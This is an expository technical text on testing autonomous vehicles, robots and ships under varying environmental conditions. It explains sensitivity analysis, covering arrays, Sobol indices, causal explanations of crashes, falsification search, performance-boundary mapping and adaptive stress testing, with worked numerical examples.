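With only the separate totals for fog and slick roads, a modeller can give just a range for the share of drives with both. At site A, that share could be from 0 to 5%, since it cannot exceed the share with fog. At site B, it could be from 0 to 30%. It would be zero if, for instance, the fog came in mild weather and the roads were slick only on clear, frosty nights. The modeller therefore cannot tell from the totals which site is more dangerous for this car.

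## Measuring which environmental factors matter

The car in the fog-and-friction example has only two environmental factors, so four tests show how both affect it. A real system may have dozens, and its testers have to decide which ones deserve careful modelling and further tests. Sensitivity analysis helps by varying a model's inputs and measuring how much its output changes. Usually only a few inputs matter much, as Iooss and Lemaître note in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014), so testers often start with a method that needs little computation to discard the rest.

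The table shows how many runs the main methods need for ten factors. In the first four rows, each factor has two levels, such as fog and no fog.

| Method | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 11 | the effect of each factor from one starting point |
| Fractional factorial | 32 to 128 | average effects and, with 128 runs, interactions between pairs |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | the outcome of every combination |
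| Pairwise covering array | 6 | at least one test of every pair of values |
| Morris screening | 44 to 110 | a rough ranking and a warning of interactions |
| Sobol indices | about 100,000 | each factor's share of the variation in the outcome |

### One factor at a time

The simplest method is to start from a baseline, usually good conditions, and change one factor at a time while keeping the others at their baseline values. If the outcome changes, only that factor can be responsible.

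In the fog-and-friction example, a tester who changes one factor at a time from clear air and a dry road misses the crash, because no test combines fog with a slick road. Testing more levels of each factor would help only if one factor became bad enough to cause a crash by itself, such as fog so thick that the car detected the obstacle at less than 35.5 metres. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) similarly warns that one-factor tests of computer systems will miss a method's advantage if it depends on two factors aligning.

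The result also depends on the baseline. If the tester had started on a dry road in fog, changing the friction would have caused a crash.

Local sensitivity analysis is a version of this method that uses very small changes, in effect measuring a slope. For the same car, lowering the friction coefficient by 0.05 lengthens the stopping distance by 1.7 metres from a starting value of 0.8, but by 13.6 metres from 0.3. A slope measured on a dry road is therefore a poor estimate of the slope on a slick one. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends local analysis mainly for settings that engineers choose themselves, such as the threshold of a safety mechanism. When applied to uncertain conditions, local analysis assumes that the system responds roughly linearly, which is not true of most hazardous scenarios.

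### Designed experiments

A full factorial experiment runs every combination of the chosen levels, as Vassilev and colleagues did with their first 972 stop-sign scenarios. It finds every interaction between those levels, but the number of runs multiplies with each added factor. A fractional factorial experiment runs only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. The four tests below are half of the full experiment for fog, a slick road and darkness. This example assumes that darkness has no effect on the car.

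| Test | Fog | Slick road | Darkness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | stops |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | stops |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | stops |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | hits the obstacle |

The average effect of fog is the failure rate in the two foggy tests minus the rate in the other two, or 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The effect of a slick road is also 0.5. But the same calculation gives darkness an effect of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, as though darkness prevented crashes.

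Darkness appears to have an effect in these four tests because they are dark exactly when either fog or a slick road is present, but not both. The apparent effect is really the joint effect of fog and friction, which these tests cannot separate from the effect of darkness. Running the four missing combinations would bring the estimated effect of darkness to zero. Testing a larger fraction of the combinations avoids this problem for pairs of factors. With ten factors, 128 of the 1,024 combinations are enough to estimate every pairwise interaction, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

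### Covering every pair of values

A tester who wants to find failures, not estimate effects, can use a covering array, which is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any two factors (or any three, for a stronger array) appears at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate these arrays, including ACTS and PICT, and describes ways to order the tests when there is time to run only some of them.

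The four tests above are a pairwise covering array, and the last one finds the crash. They would miss a failure that needed fog, a slick road and darkness together. With ten two-level factors, six tests cover every pair and twelve cover every triple. With five levels each, pairwise coverage takes at least 25 tests, because any two factors have 25 combinations, but the full grid takes nearly ten million.

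*WM-Cov* (2026) judges whether a set of simulated drives is adequate by taking a weighted average of the share of single categories and the share of pairs that the drives cover. It includes pairs because driving failures often come from a combination of context and behaviour. The three one-factor tests of fog and friction cover all four single values but only three of the four pairs. With equal weights they would score 87.5% despite missing the only failure, so the pair score needs to be reported separately.

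The failures a covering array can find also depend on the levels chosen for each factor. In the earlier junction example, the autopilot failed only when the oncoming vehicle was between 60 and 67 metres away. An array with gaps of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 metres would never test that band. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to use the array to select intervals and then draw exact values from within them, often according to how common those values are on real roads. The tests can then include a distance in the failure band, but this isn't guaranteed.

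*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead adds tests near known boundaries to an array of factors such as speed, friction, lighting and hidden pedestrians. It also advises testers to use known rules. One is that lower friction never makes a scenario easier, so if the car passes on a slick road, testers can skip the same test on a road with more grip. This rule holds for tyres but can fail for a whole system. Suppose the fog-and-friction car slows from 20 to 17 m/s when it measures a friction coefficient of 0.3 or less. In fog, it would stop in time at 0.3 but crash at 0.35, because it would still be travelling at 20 m/s.

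If the outcome varies by chance, one run per combination is not enough either. The same framework recommends Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate. After ten passes in ten runs, the 95% interval still includes failure rates up to 28%.

### Morris screening

Morris screening repeats the one-factor method from several random starting points. It changes factor *j* by a step Δ and calculates the "elementary effect"

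E_j = [f(x + Δ in factor j) − f(x)] / Δ

where f(x) is the system's outcome in conditions x. After *r* repetitions, each factor has *r* elementary effects. The average of their absolute values, μ*, measures the factor's importance. Their standard deviation, σ, is small if the factor has the same effect everywhere and large if its effect depends on its own level or on other factors. The method takes r(k + 1) runs for *k* factors, and *r* is usually between 4 and 10.

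Iooss and Lemaître use a simple model of a river and a dyke with eight inputs. In five repetitions totalling 45 runs, they found that the river's length, width and upstream level had no noticeable influence, so they fixed these three and studied the other five in more detail. The height of the overflow responded almost linearly to its inputs, but the cost of the dyke and any flooding, calculated from the same model, showed strong non-linear effects or interactions. Whether factors interact therefore depends partly on which output the tester measures.

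For the fog-and-friction car, let the outcome be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Adding fog changes the outcome by 0 on a dry road and by 1 on a slick one. If the starting points are equally likely to be dry or slick, μ* and σ are both about 0.5, and the large σ suggests an interaction. With only four repetitions, there is a one in 16 chance that every change of fog happens on a dry road and the tester misses the effect.

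In this basic form, the method picks levels evenly, so a condition that occurs once a year counts as much as one that occurs daily. It describes the system's response (*R*) without accounting for exposure.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices do take exposure into account. They treat the factors as random, with the probabilities of the place where the system will operate, and divide up the variance of the outcome Y. The first-order index of factor X_i is

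S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X_i] is the average outcome when X_i is known and everything else varies. If this average hardly changes with X_i, the index is close to zero. The total index adds every interaction in which the factor takes part. For independent factors, it is

S_Ti = 1 − Var(E[Y | all factors except X_i]) / Var(Y)

At site A, fog is present on 5% of drives and slick roads on 10%. If they are independent, the car crashes on 0.5% of drives, and the variance of Y is 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975. The indices follow in three steps:

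1. In fog, the car crashes on 10% of drives (those with a slick road), and without fog it never does. The variance of this average is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10² = 0.000475, which gives fog a first-order index of 0.095.
2. On slick roads, it crashes on 5% of drives. The variance is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05² = 0.000225, and the index for friction is 0.045.
3. The remaining 0.86 is the interaction. Adding it to each first-order index gives total indices of 0.95 for fog and 0.90 for friction.

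A tester who looked only at first-order indices might dismiss both factors, even though the car crashes only when both are present. The total indices show that both matter, but not which factors interact with each other. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the same interaction.

Neither index shows whether increasing a factor improves or worsens performance. *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026) found that wheel radius affected performance most, but the best radius was between about 9 and 12 centimetres, so a larger wheel was not always better. Finding this required a separate plot of performance against radius.

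The same system can have different Sobol indices in different environments. At site B, where fog and slick roads each occur on 30% of drives, the same car has a first-order index of 0.23 for each factor, and the interaction falls to 0.54. Interactions generally take up more of the variance as failure becomes rarer, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows for a sum of three random inputs. First-order indices are therefore least informative about rare accidents, which matter most for safety.

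The ranking can also reverse when the tester measures a different outcome. Suppose the tester measures the distance left when the car stops, instead of whether it crashes. The effects of fog (40 metres) and a slick road (42.5 metres) on that distance add together, so there is no interaction. The first-order indices at site A become 0.32 for fog and 0.68 for friction. Friction now ranks first because slick roads are more common than fog. Fog ranked first for crashes for the same reason, since the dangerous combination is fog on a slick road, and a foggy road is more likely to be slick than a slick road is to be foggy.

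All these figures assume that the factors are independent. In the linked version of site A, where fog occurs on 40% of drives with slick roads, the first-order formula gives 0.79 for fog and 0.375 for friction. These add up to more than 1, so they can't be shares of the variance. The total index for fog, at 0.625, is even smaller than its first-order index. Shapley effects solve the problem by averaging the variance that a factor explains over every order in which the tester could learn the factors. Fog explains 0.79 of the variance if it comes first and 0.625 if it comes second, an average of 0.71. Friction gets the remaining 0.29.

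### The cost of Sobol indices

Estimating a single Sobol index to within 10% can take about 10,000 runs, according to Iooss and Lemaître. At that rate, ten factors need 100,000 runs, which would take one computer about ten weeks at a minute per run. Spreading the samples more evenly sometimes reduces the number of runs by a factor of ten, but rare failures increase it. In a worked example with a failure probability of about 1.4%, *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) used 600,000 points and still estimated some of the small first-order indices poorly.

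*Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) proposes saving runs by reusing failures that a search has already found. At site A, 0.5% of drives end in a crash, 5% of drives have fog, and every crash happens in fog. Without another run, a tester can calculate the crash rate in fog as 0.5/5 = 10%, which is all the first-order index requires. The method can estimate total indices only when there are few factors.

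Another way to reduce the computation is to use a surrogate model. The rover study ran 2,000 detailed simulations of wheels on soil, trained a surrogate on them and calculated the indices from 40,000 of the surrogate's predictions. The surrogate explained 93% of the variance in simulations outside its training set. That is good enough to rank the main factors, but the unexplained 7% could include a small interaction between factors.

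Sobol analysis is worth the extra computation if interactions between factors are strong. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026) compared one-factor and Sobol rankings for radio links between vehicles and roadside stations. For the probability that two transmissions collide, vehicle speed ranked first under both methods, and the first-order indices added up to about 0.90. For average message delay, where interactions were strong, the two rankings differed. A tester can't know in advance whether interactions will be strong, but a Morris screening gives some indication and takes little computation.

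Scatter plots are sometimes enough to show which factors matter. In a worked example, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* runs 100,000 simulations of a car approaching a partly blocked lane. The estimated rate of injuries in the upper severity classes is about 1.1 per million hours, roughly ten times the permitted rate. Scatter plots show that the risk depends mainly on the car's speed and that more accurate control would hardly reduce it. Lowering the maximum speed everywhere would make the system much less useful. Fleet data show that vehicles intrude into the lane when traffic next to it is congested, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane, and use a local analysis to set the limit.

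### A robot that follows signs

*A Conceptual Framework for Refining Influence Knowledge from Simulation Evidence* (Da Silva Oliveira, Deantoni and Ferry, 2026) uses Morris screening to improve an engineering team's model of how a system depends on its surroundings. The model consists of "influences", each of which links design choices and environmental factors to a "system response property", a measurable aspect of the system's behaviour such as braking distance. One property can affect another, so influences form chains. Engineers can start with only a list of suspected factors and add a formula or table once they have evidence from simulations.

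One example is a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that finds its way indoors by following signs for left, right and stop. It must find each new sign within 4 seconds, keep its average speed above 0.05 m/s and its top speed below 1 m/s, and keep the sign close to the centre of its camera image. The control software ran in Simulink, and the robotics simulator Gazebo modelled the robot's surroundings.

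The team first drew up four influences. Lighting, the transparency of the walls and the "blob size" setting of the image software affect how often the robot detects a sign. Floor friction and the commanded speed affect its average speed. The other two concern how well it tracks a sign and how long it spends turning to find the next one. The researchers screened each influence separately, with two runs per setting to measure random variation, and used 142 runs in total. These are the results for the three influences that include environmental factors:

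| Property | Factor | μ* | σ | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frames with a sign detected | blob size | 0.227 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| | lighting | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| | wall transparency | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Average speed (m/s) | commanded speed | 0.152 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| | floor friction | 0.031 | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Time spent turning (s) | floor friction | 2.44 | 3.84 | 0.68 |
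| | controller gain | 2.31 | 3.54 | 0.68 |
| | commanded speed | 1.80 | 1.61 | 0.68 |

Blob size mattered about 19 times as much as lighting. Floor friction had a modest effect on average speed. It had the largest effect of any factor on turning time, but its lead over the controller gain is far too small to be reliable.

To decide which factors to keep, the researchers multiplied each factor's μ* by its step size and compared the result with the random variation, 0.0048. They removed wall transparency because its result was 0.0007, well below that threshold. They kept lighting but did not publish its step size. With a step of 0.1, the size implied for wall transparency, the result for lighting would be 0.0012, and it should also have been removed. Keeping lighting would require a step of at least 0.4.

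The evidence on lighting is also weak because nearly all of the measured effect must come from one repetition. The number of settings implies four repetitions per factor. With four effects, σ can be at most twice μ*, and it reaches that limit only if three of the effects are zero. For lighting, σ is 1.9 times μ*. Lighting may matter only in certain conditions, or one pair of runs may have been unusual. Most of friction's effect on average speed must also come from a single repetition.

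The researchers did another 32 runs to test friction. For every extra 0.1 m/s commanded, the robot gained about 0.078 m/s on the slipperiest floors and 0.089 m/s on those with the most grip. They stored these slopes in the influence as a lookup table for designers. It makes physical sense that the robot gains more speed on floors with more grip, but the exact slopes are uncertain because they come from only 16 settings split among three ranges of friction and have no margins of error.

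Da Silva Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the chosen ranges and the small number of repetitions, and that they have tested the method on only one robot. Their framework can also reveal a missing factor, but only if engineers have listed it as a candidate and can vary it in the simulator. In the study, they removed a factor but did not demonstrate adding one.

### Explaining a single failure

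After a crash, engineers want to know which conditions caused it, and the answer may be a factor that hardly matters on average. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a simulated car on an obstacle course. Statistical causal models use many past cases to predict future ones, whereas "actual causality" is used to explain a single past event by considering what would have happened if parts of it had been different.

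Their method looks for a sufficient explanation, a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash without any of the others and in which every obstacle is needed. To find one, it reruns the simulation with different subsets of the obstacles. The explanation can include only obstacles that the car observed. The car must also hit the same obstacle as before, because otherwise the method might explain a different crash.

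In 32 crashes with 6 to 15 obstacles, the median explanation contained two or three obstacles. Trying every subset took a median of 1,152 runs with 15 obstacles. Another method removes obstacles at random to estimate which ones matter, then tries those first. With 200 such trial runs, it found equally small explanations in a median of 399 runs. With six obstacles, however, it took 237 runs, compared with 64 for trying every subset.

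A crash can have more than one sufficient explanation, so finding one does not show how to prevent the crash. In an example from *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026), obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause a crash into obstacle 6, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because the second set is still complete, but removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does. Yaacov and colleagues call this pair a necessary explanation, meaning a minimal set of elements whose removal changes the outcome.

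But under their definition, the outcome also changes if the car misses obstacle 6 and hits another, so an engineer who wants a safe drive still has to check that the car reaches the end of the track.

Necessary explanations are useful for finding a similar scenario without the original failure. With 400 runs per crash, Yaacov and colleagues compared their method with random changes and an earlier method, DeCaF. In the simpler of two driving simulators, their method and random changes both succeeded every time, but their method moved the obstacles less. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, its average change was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes. In the more difficult simulator, their method also had the highest success rate.

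These methods vary obstacles but not the weather. Elimelech and colleagues treat anything that affects the whole scene as fixed, partly because changing it could turn the crash into a different kind of failure. For a crash in uniform fog on a slick road, their explanation would list obstacles but not the fog or the slick road surface.

A tester could extend the idea by treating clear air and a dry road as the absence of a condition. The fog-and-friction crash would then have one sufficient explanation, fog and a slick road together, and two necessary ones, fog and the slick road individually, since removing either prevents the crash. The Sobol indices differ between sites A and B, but these explanations do not, because they concern a single crash and so do not depend on how often its conditions occur.

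Fog and friction also vary by degree, and a small improvement may be enough to avoid a crash. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* by moving obstacles instead of only removing them. They give each obstacle a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the size of the smallest change involving it that avoids the crash. In their example, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so the older measure gave all five a responsibility of 1. The new measure gave the three obstacles in the sufficient explanation 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, and the other two 0.38 and 0.36. Searches guided by these values generally needed fewer runs to find an explanation.

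Applying this measure to weather would require a common scale for friction and detection distance. The fog-and-friction car would stop in time if the friction coefficient rose from 0.3 to just over 0.41, or if thinner fog let it detect the obstacle at 78 metres instead of 60. Which change is smaller depends on how many metres of detection distance the tester counts as equal to 0.1 of friction. Obstacle changes don't have this problem because they are all distances on the same track.

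## Searching for the conditions where behaviour changes or fails

Once testers know which environmental factors matter, they can search for the values that cause problems. A search algorithm simulates some scenarios, uses the results to choose the next ones, and repeats this until it finds what the tester wants. Different aims need different algorithms, because a search that quickly finds one crash may give little idea of where crashes begin or how often they happen.

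| Aim | Input, besides the simulator | Method | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find any failure | a requirement and, ideally, a measure of how close each run came to breaking it | change the environment step by step towards failure | one environment in which the system fails |
| Map performance boundaries | a range for each factor and a way to score each run | add tests where similar scenarios had different outcomes | pairs of similar scenarios with different outcomes |
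| Estimate how often failures occur | the probability of each environment, *p*(*e*) | draw environments at random and count the failures, with weights if necessary | a failure rate with a margin of error |

### Finding a failure

Falsification is the search for an environment in which the system breaks a requirement. It is much easier with a measure of how close each run came to failure. For the car in the fog-and-friction example, this could be the distance left over when it stops. The car passes the tests in fog alone and on a slick road alone, but both reduce this distance, the slick road slightly more. A search that keeps the slick road, because it is the more harmful change, and then adds fog will find the crash. With ten two-level factors, this kind of search takes at most 56 runs, while testing every combination takes 1,024.

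However, always taking the most harmful step can leave a search stuck. If two conditions are harmless separately but dangerous together, neither stands out as a first step. Search algorithms therefore combine these greedy steps with exploratory ones.

Elimelech and colleagues call their method "meta-planning" because it uses algorithms with which robots plan their paths. Such an algorithm grows a tree of reachable positions until a branch arrives at the goal. In meta-planning, each point on the tree is a complete test, consisting of an environment, the system's path through it and the sensor readings along the way. The goal is any test in which the system fails. The search has five steps:

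1. Simulate the system in a starting environment.
2. Choose an earlier test to build on. In greedy rounds, this is the test that came closest to failure. In exploratory rounds, the algorithm can draw a random environment and choose the earlier test most similar to it.
3. Alter the environment of the chosen test by moving or replacing one or more obstacles.
4. Work out when the system would first sense the difference, and rerun the simulation from that moment.
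5. Stop if the system has broken the requirement. Otherwise, add the new test to the tree and return to step 2.

In the example of a car on an obstacle course, closeness to failure is the smallest distance between the car and an obstacle or the edge of the track. For step 4, the simulator places the car at each point on its original path, generates a sensor reading in the altered environment and compares it with the reading recorded there. This takes less computation than rerunning the drive because it doesn't run the controller or simulate the car's motion.

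Partial reruns save more when fewer obstacles change. If obstacles are equally likely to come into view at any moment of the drive, nudging one means rerunning half the drive on average, and nudging three means rerunning three quarters, because the rerun has to start when the first changed obstacle comes into view. Occasionally replacing every obstacle can still be worthwhile, because it gives a stuck search a fresh start.

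Meta-planning evaluates complete runs, so it can also find cases where the system never does something it should, such as reaching the end of the track. Earlier planning-based methods check a run as it unfolds and stop at the first unsafe moment. This works for a requirement like "never hit anything", but not for reaching the end of the track, because a car that hasn't got there after ten seconds may still do so.

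Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on a car with a neural-network controller, using three obstacles and winding tracks of three lengths. They report that it outperformed alternative methods. Many of the runs are partial, so they measure effort by the number of control steps simulated rather than the number of tests. Since the search changes only obstacles, a tester interested in uniform fog would have to repeat it at several fog densities or use another method.

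If a falsification search finds no failure, the system may be safe, or the search may have been too short or covered the wrong conditions. A successful search gives the tester only one example of failure. To learn how far conditions can worsen before the system's behaviour changes, the tester has to map the boundary.

### Mapping performance boundaries

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) searches for performance boundaries directly. Mullins and his colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed it to help naval test sites choose scenarios for underwater vehicles. It works as follows:

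1. The tester chooses which factors to vary, sets a range for each, and decides how to score a mission, for example by whether the vehicle reached its waypoint and whether it came back.
2. The tool simulates a first batch of random scenarios and scores them.
3. It fits a surrogate model to the scores. This model estimates how much outcomes vary around any point that the tool has not tested yet.
4. It draws many candidate scenarios at random, uses the surrogate to rank them by how informative they would be, and simulates the best ones. It then returns to step 3, until it has used up its allotted number of runs.
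5. It groups the results by outcome. With yes-or-no scores, each combination of answers is one kind of outcome. With continuous scores, such as the amount of fuel used, a clustering algorithm finds the groups. A second algorithm then separates scenarios that had the same outcome but lie in different parts of the test space.
6. For each scenario, it finds the nearest one with a different outcome, and keeps the pair if the two are close enough together. A boundary lies somewhere between them.

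The ranking in step 4 determines where the tests go. In the version that Mullins found most effective, the surrogate looks only at the K tests nearest to a candidate and gives the candidate the score

M = (σ_K)^g × (d_K)^v

where σ_K measures how much the outcomes of those neighbours differ, d_K is their average distance from the candidate, and g and v set the balance between the two. A high score means that the neighbours disagree and are far away. For outcomes that are categories, the measure of disagreement is the share of pairs of neighbours with different outcomes. If five out of ten neighbours succeed and five fail, 25 of the 45 pairs differ, which gives 0.56. If only one fails, the result is 0.2, and if none do, it is 0.

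The formula gives a score of zero to any candidate whose neighbours all had the same outcome, however far away they are. The search can therefore miss a small region of failure inside a large region of success if no early test lands in it. If the region of failure fills 1% of the test space, 50 random tests have a 61% chance of missing it.

Mullins first tried the tool on artificial functions whose boundaries he knew, and compared it with a Sobol sequence, which spreads tests evenly over the whole space. On a function with three inputs, 12.2% of the tool's first 3,000 tests fell near a boundary, compared with 3.5% for the Sobol sequence. After somewhat more than 10,000 tests, the tool had covered 90% of the boundary and the other methods about half as much. The tool also did better on two functions with two inputs, but Mullins's figures for these two functions are almost identical, which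 may be a copying error.

#### Irrelevant factors

The tool lost nearly all its advantage over evenly spread tests when Mullins added irrelevant inputs to the three-input function. With up to ten of them, the share of tests near a boundary fell by about 90%. Irrelevant factors distort the distances between scenarios. If every factor runs from 0 to 1, two scenarios that differ only in ten random irrelevant factors are typically about 1.3 apart, while two that differ only in being at opposite ends of one relevant factor are 1 apart. The "nearest" tests are therefore often those with similar irrelevant settings.

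He solved most of the problem by having the tool estimate each factor's importance after every batch and shrink the range of unimportant factors before measuring distances. The ten irrelevant inputs then reduced the share of tests near a boundary by only about 15%.

#### The simulated underwater mission

Mullins then applied the corrected version to a simulated underwater vehicle in a 3 by 3 kilometre area. The vehicle had to survey three areas in order of priority, surface in a fourth during a set time window to transmit its data, avoid obstacles and a forbidden zone, and return to a recovery point. The tide reached 3 m/s, which was also the vehicle's top speed, so the vehicle could not move forward against the current at peak tide.

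The tests varied 18 factors, including the start time (and therefore the tide), the transmission window and the positions of the obstacles. Each run had one of four outcomes, depending on whether the vehicle completed its mission and whether it obeyed all the safety rules. Mullins deliberately gave the vehicle imperfect decision software so that all four outcomes would occur reasonably often.

He submitted a million runs for each method, of which 883,000 were valid with the tool and 850,000 with the Sobol sequence. The most common boundary was between "safe but incomplete" and "neither safe nor complete". Its share of the boundary tests was 20% lower with the tool, while the shares of the rarer boundaries were at least 50% higher. The tool's tests were also about 10% closer to a boundary on average.

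This is a real improvement for a tester interested in rare changes of behaviour, but it is much smaller than the improvement on the artificial functions. Even 850,000 runs cover the 18 factors only as densely as a grid with about two levels per factor. By Mullins's conversion, a gap of 0.01 in the scaled distance between two scenarios can correspond to 27 minutes in the start time or 457 metres in the position of an obstacle, so a pair on either side of a boundary may still differ in many ways. The mission's true boundaries are also unknown, so Mullins could not calculate how much of them the tool had found.

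Individual pairs of scenarios were still informative. In one pair, the vehicle took the same path in both scenarios until it came to a long barrier, which it got around in only one of them. In another pair, a shorter transmission window made the vehicle set off for the transmission area earlier. It wasted less fuel trying to get past a barrier and completed its mission, but later ran so low on fuel that it cut through the forbidden zone to get home. With the longer window, it stayed out of the zone but did not finish the mission. A tester would be unlikely to guess that a shorter window could help the vehicle complete its tasks.

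#### Noise

In real water, the same scenario can end differently from one run to the next. Mullins tested two forms of this randomness on an artificial function. In the first, outcomes were uncertain only near the boundary, as when a vehicle passes close to a forbidden zone and sometimes drifts into it. The tool worked well until the uncertain region had a standard deviation of about 0.35, on factors scaled from 0 to 1. It then spread its tests much as the Sobol sequence did.

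In the second form, any run could have the wrong outcome, wherever it was. This did more damage, and the tool's performance fell steeply as the error rate rose from 0 to 10%, though it stayed better than the Sobol sequence. A single wrong outcome makes neighbouring runs appear to disagree, so the tool runs more tests there. If 5% of outcomes are wrong and the surrogate looks at ten neighbours, there is a 40% chance that at least one is misleading.

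Mullins also added random currents and navigation errors to a simulated underwater mission with five varying factors, and ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In one of these scenarios, the vehicle returned safely about half the time and otherwise hit an obstacle on its way back. Small differences in its estimated position changed the point at which it decided it was too low on fuel to continue.

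Mullins wanted to find changes in behaviour like this one, but the pass-or-fail mission score varied less here than in many less interesting scenarios. The change was obvious only in the vehicle's closest distance to the survey area, so a search guided by the mission score alone could have missed it. He therefore extended the tool to find boundaries in individual scores, and later used it to choose scenarios for trials with a real vehicle.

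### Finding likely failures

A search that can put obstacles anywhere may find a crash that requires an arrangement no real road would have. Engineers could spend weeks on this failure while a more common problem went unnoticed. One way to address this is to weight each failure by the likelihood of the conditions that cause it.

Adaptive stress testing includes this weighting in the search. It treats a test as a sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or movements of other vehicles. Each has a probability, which the tester estimates from data or asks experts to judge. Among all the sequences that end in failure, the search looks for the one with the highest value of

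Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂) × … × Pr(xₙ)

Suppose another ship's course changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and either one sudden 20-degree turn or four 5-degree turns would cause a collision. If the ship otherwise holds its course, the four small turns are about 400 times (e⁶) as likely as the single large one, so the search ranks them higher.

The method finds such sequences by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for each and gradually shifts towards those that earn higher rewards. Here the actions are disturbances, and the reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances earn lower rewards. If the run ends without a failure, the program also receives a penalty proportional to how far the system was from failing. This penalty lets the program learn from runs before it has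 caused its first failure. Sitorus and colleagues describe an early application that looked for the most likely mid-air collisions involving a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

#### Collisions between simulated ships

Sitorus and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on the simulated ship described earlier, whose collision-avoidance system turns to starboard when another vessel comes too close. In previous studies of this kind, the program adjusted the other ship's acceleration at short, regular intervals, which produced erratic paths and ships that kept steering at their target. Sitorus and colleagues instead let the program set up to five waypoints for each of two other ships. The program can choose a new waypoint only when a ship nears its current one, and each new waypoint must keep the ship moving towards its destination and turn it by no more than 30 degrees.

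They trained three learning programs on 100 traffic situations. PPO and SAC are standard methods of reinforcement learning, and R-PPO is a version of PPO that remembers earlier observations. Memory should help because some of the models in the simulation hide their internal state. They trained each program five times and counted how many of the 100 situations it could turn into a collision:

| | R-PPO | PPO | SAC |
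|---|---|---|---|
| Situations ending in a collision, average | 66.8% | 65.2% | 51.8% |
| Lowest and highest of the five | 64–69% | 58–71% | 43–57% |
| Simulated decisions per training | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Average training time on 64 processor cores | 5.4 days | 6.0 days | 7.1 days |

A voyage contained at most ten of these decisions, and about six by the end of R-PPO's training. Each training run therefore took between 1 million and 1.7 million simulated voyages. A trained program needs only one voyage to attempt a collision in a given situation.

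The difference between R-PPO and PPO is too small to show that memory helped on average, since it is less than its standard error of 2.4 percentage points. R-PPO's results varied less, which may be an advantage, but that comparison also rests on only five training runs of each. Both clearly did better than SAC. SAC made the other ships turn more, which occasionally caused a collision when straighter courses did not. In one situation, where the ship under test was much faster than the other two, only SAC caused a collision. In some of the remaining situations, the other ships were too slow or too far away to reach the ship under test.

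The program steered the other ships into the tested ship's path, so these percentages are not that ship's failure rate. They also don't show how well the search would do on a good collision-avoidance system. The tested system could respond to only one vessel at a time, a weakness that Sitorus and colleagues knew about and that two approaching ships were likely to expose. They compared the three programs only with one another, so random waypoints might have produced some of the same collisions. They also counted collisions in the same 100 situations they had used for training, so the results don't show how well the programs would do in new ones.

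The results only partly answer the objection about contrived failures. Sitorus and colleagues used an assumed bell-shaped curve to penalise abrupt changes of course, instead of estimating the probability of each manoeuvre from real traffic. They also rewarded the program for steering towards an interception. The resulting paths are smoother than those in earlier studies, but a smooth path towards another ship may still be very unusual at sea.

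Their last experiment shows how easily a tester could misread a comparison between two versions of a system. They changed the collision-avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard and tested it with the R-PPO program they had already trained. Collisions fell from 68% of situations to 19%, which made the new version look far safer. They then trained the program for another 10 million decisions with both versions, after which it caused collisions in 55% of situations with either. Most of the apparent improvement came from using a program that had learned to exploit the old version, so a fair comparison requires a program trained on both.

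#### The limits of weighting by likelihood

Even with accurate probabilities, the most likely sequence of events leading to failure may not belong to the most common type of failure. Suppose one type of crash can happen through only one sequence, with a probability of one in a billion. Another type can happen through a million slightly different sequences, each with a probability of one in 100 billion. The second type has a total probability of one in 100,000, so it is 10,000 times as common, but a search for the most likely sequence would return the first type.

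An unlikely failure can also be worth fixing if it reveals a fault that would cause problems in other conditions. Ranking failures by likelihood helps engineers decide which to examine first, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rest.

### Estimating how often failures occur

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw environments at random according to *p*(*e*), simulate each one and count the failures. If failures are rare, the relative standard error of the result is about

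1/√(number of failures)

An error of 10% in the estimated failure rate requires about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, 100 failures take about 100 million runs. At a minute per run, this would take one computer 190 years, or a thousand computers ten weeks. To be 95% confident that the estimate is within 10%, a tester would need nearly four times as many runs.

Unlike the size of a grid, the number of runs that random sampling needs does not depend on the number of environmental factors. But nearly all the runs end without a failure, and each of these adds very little information.

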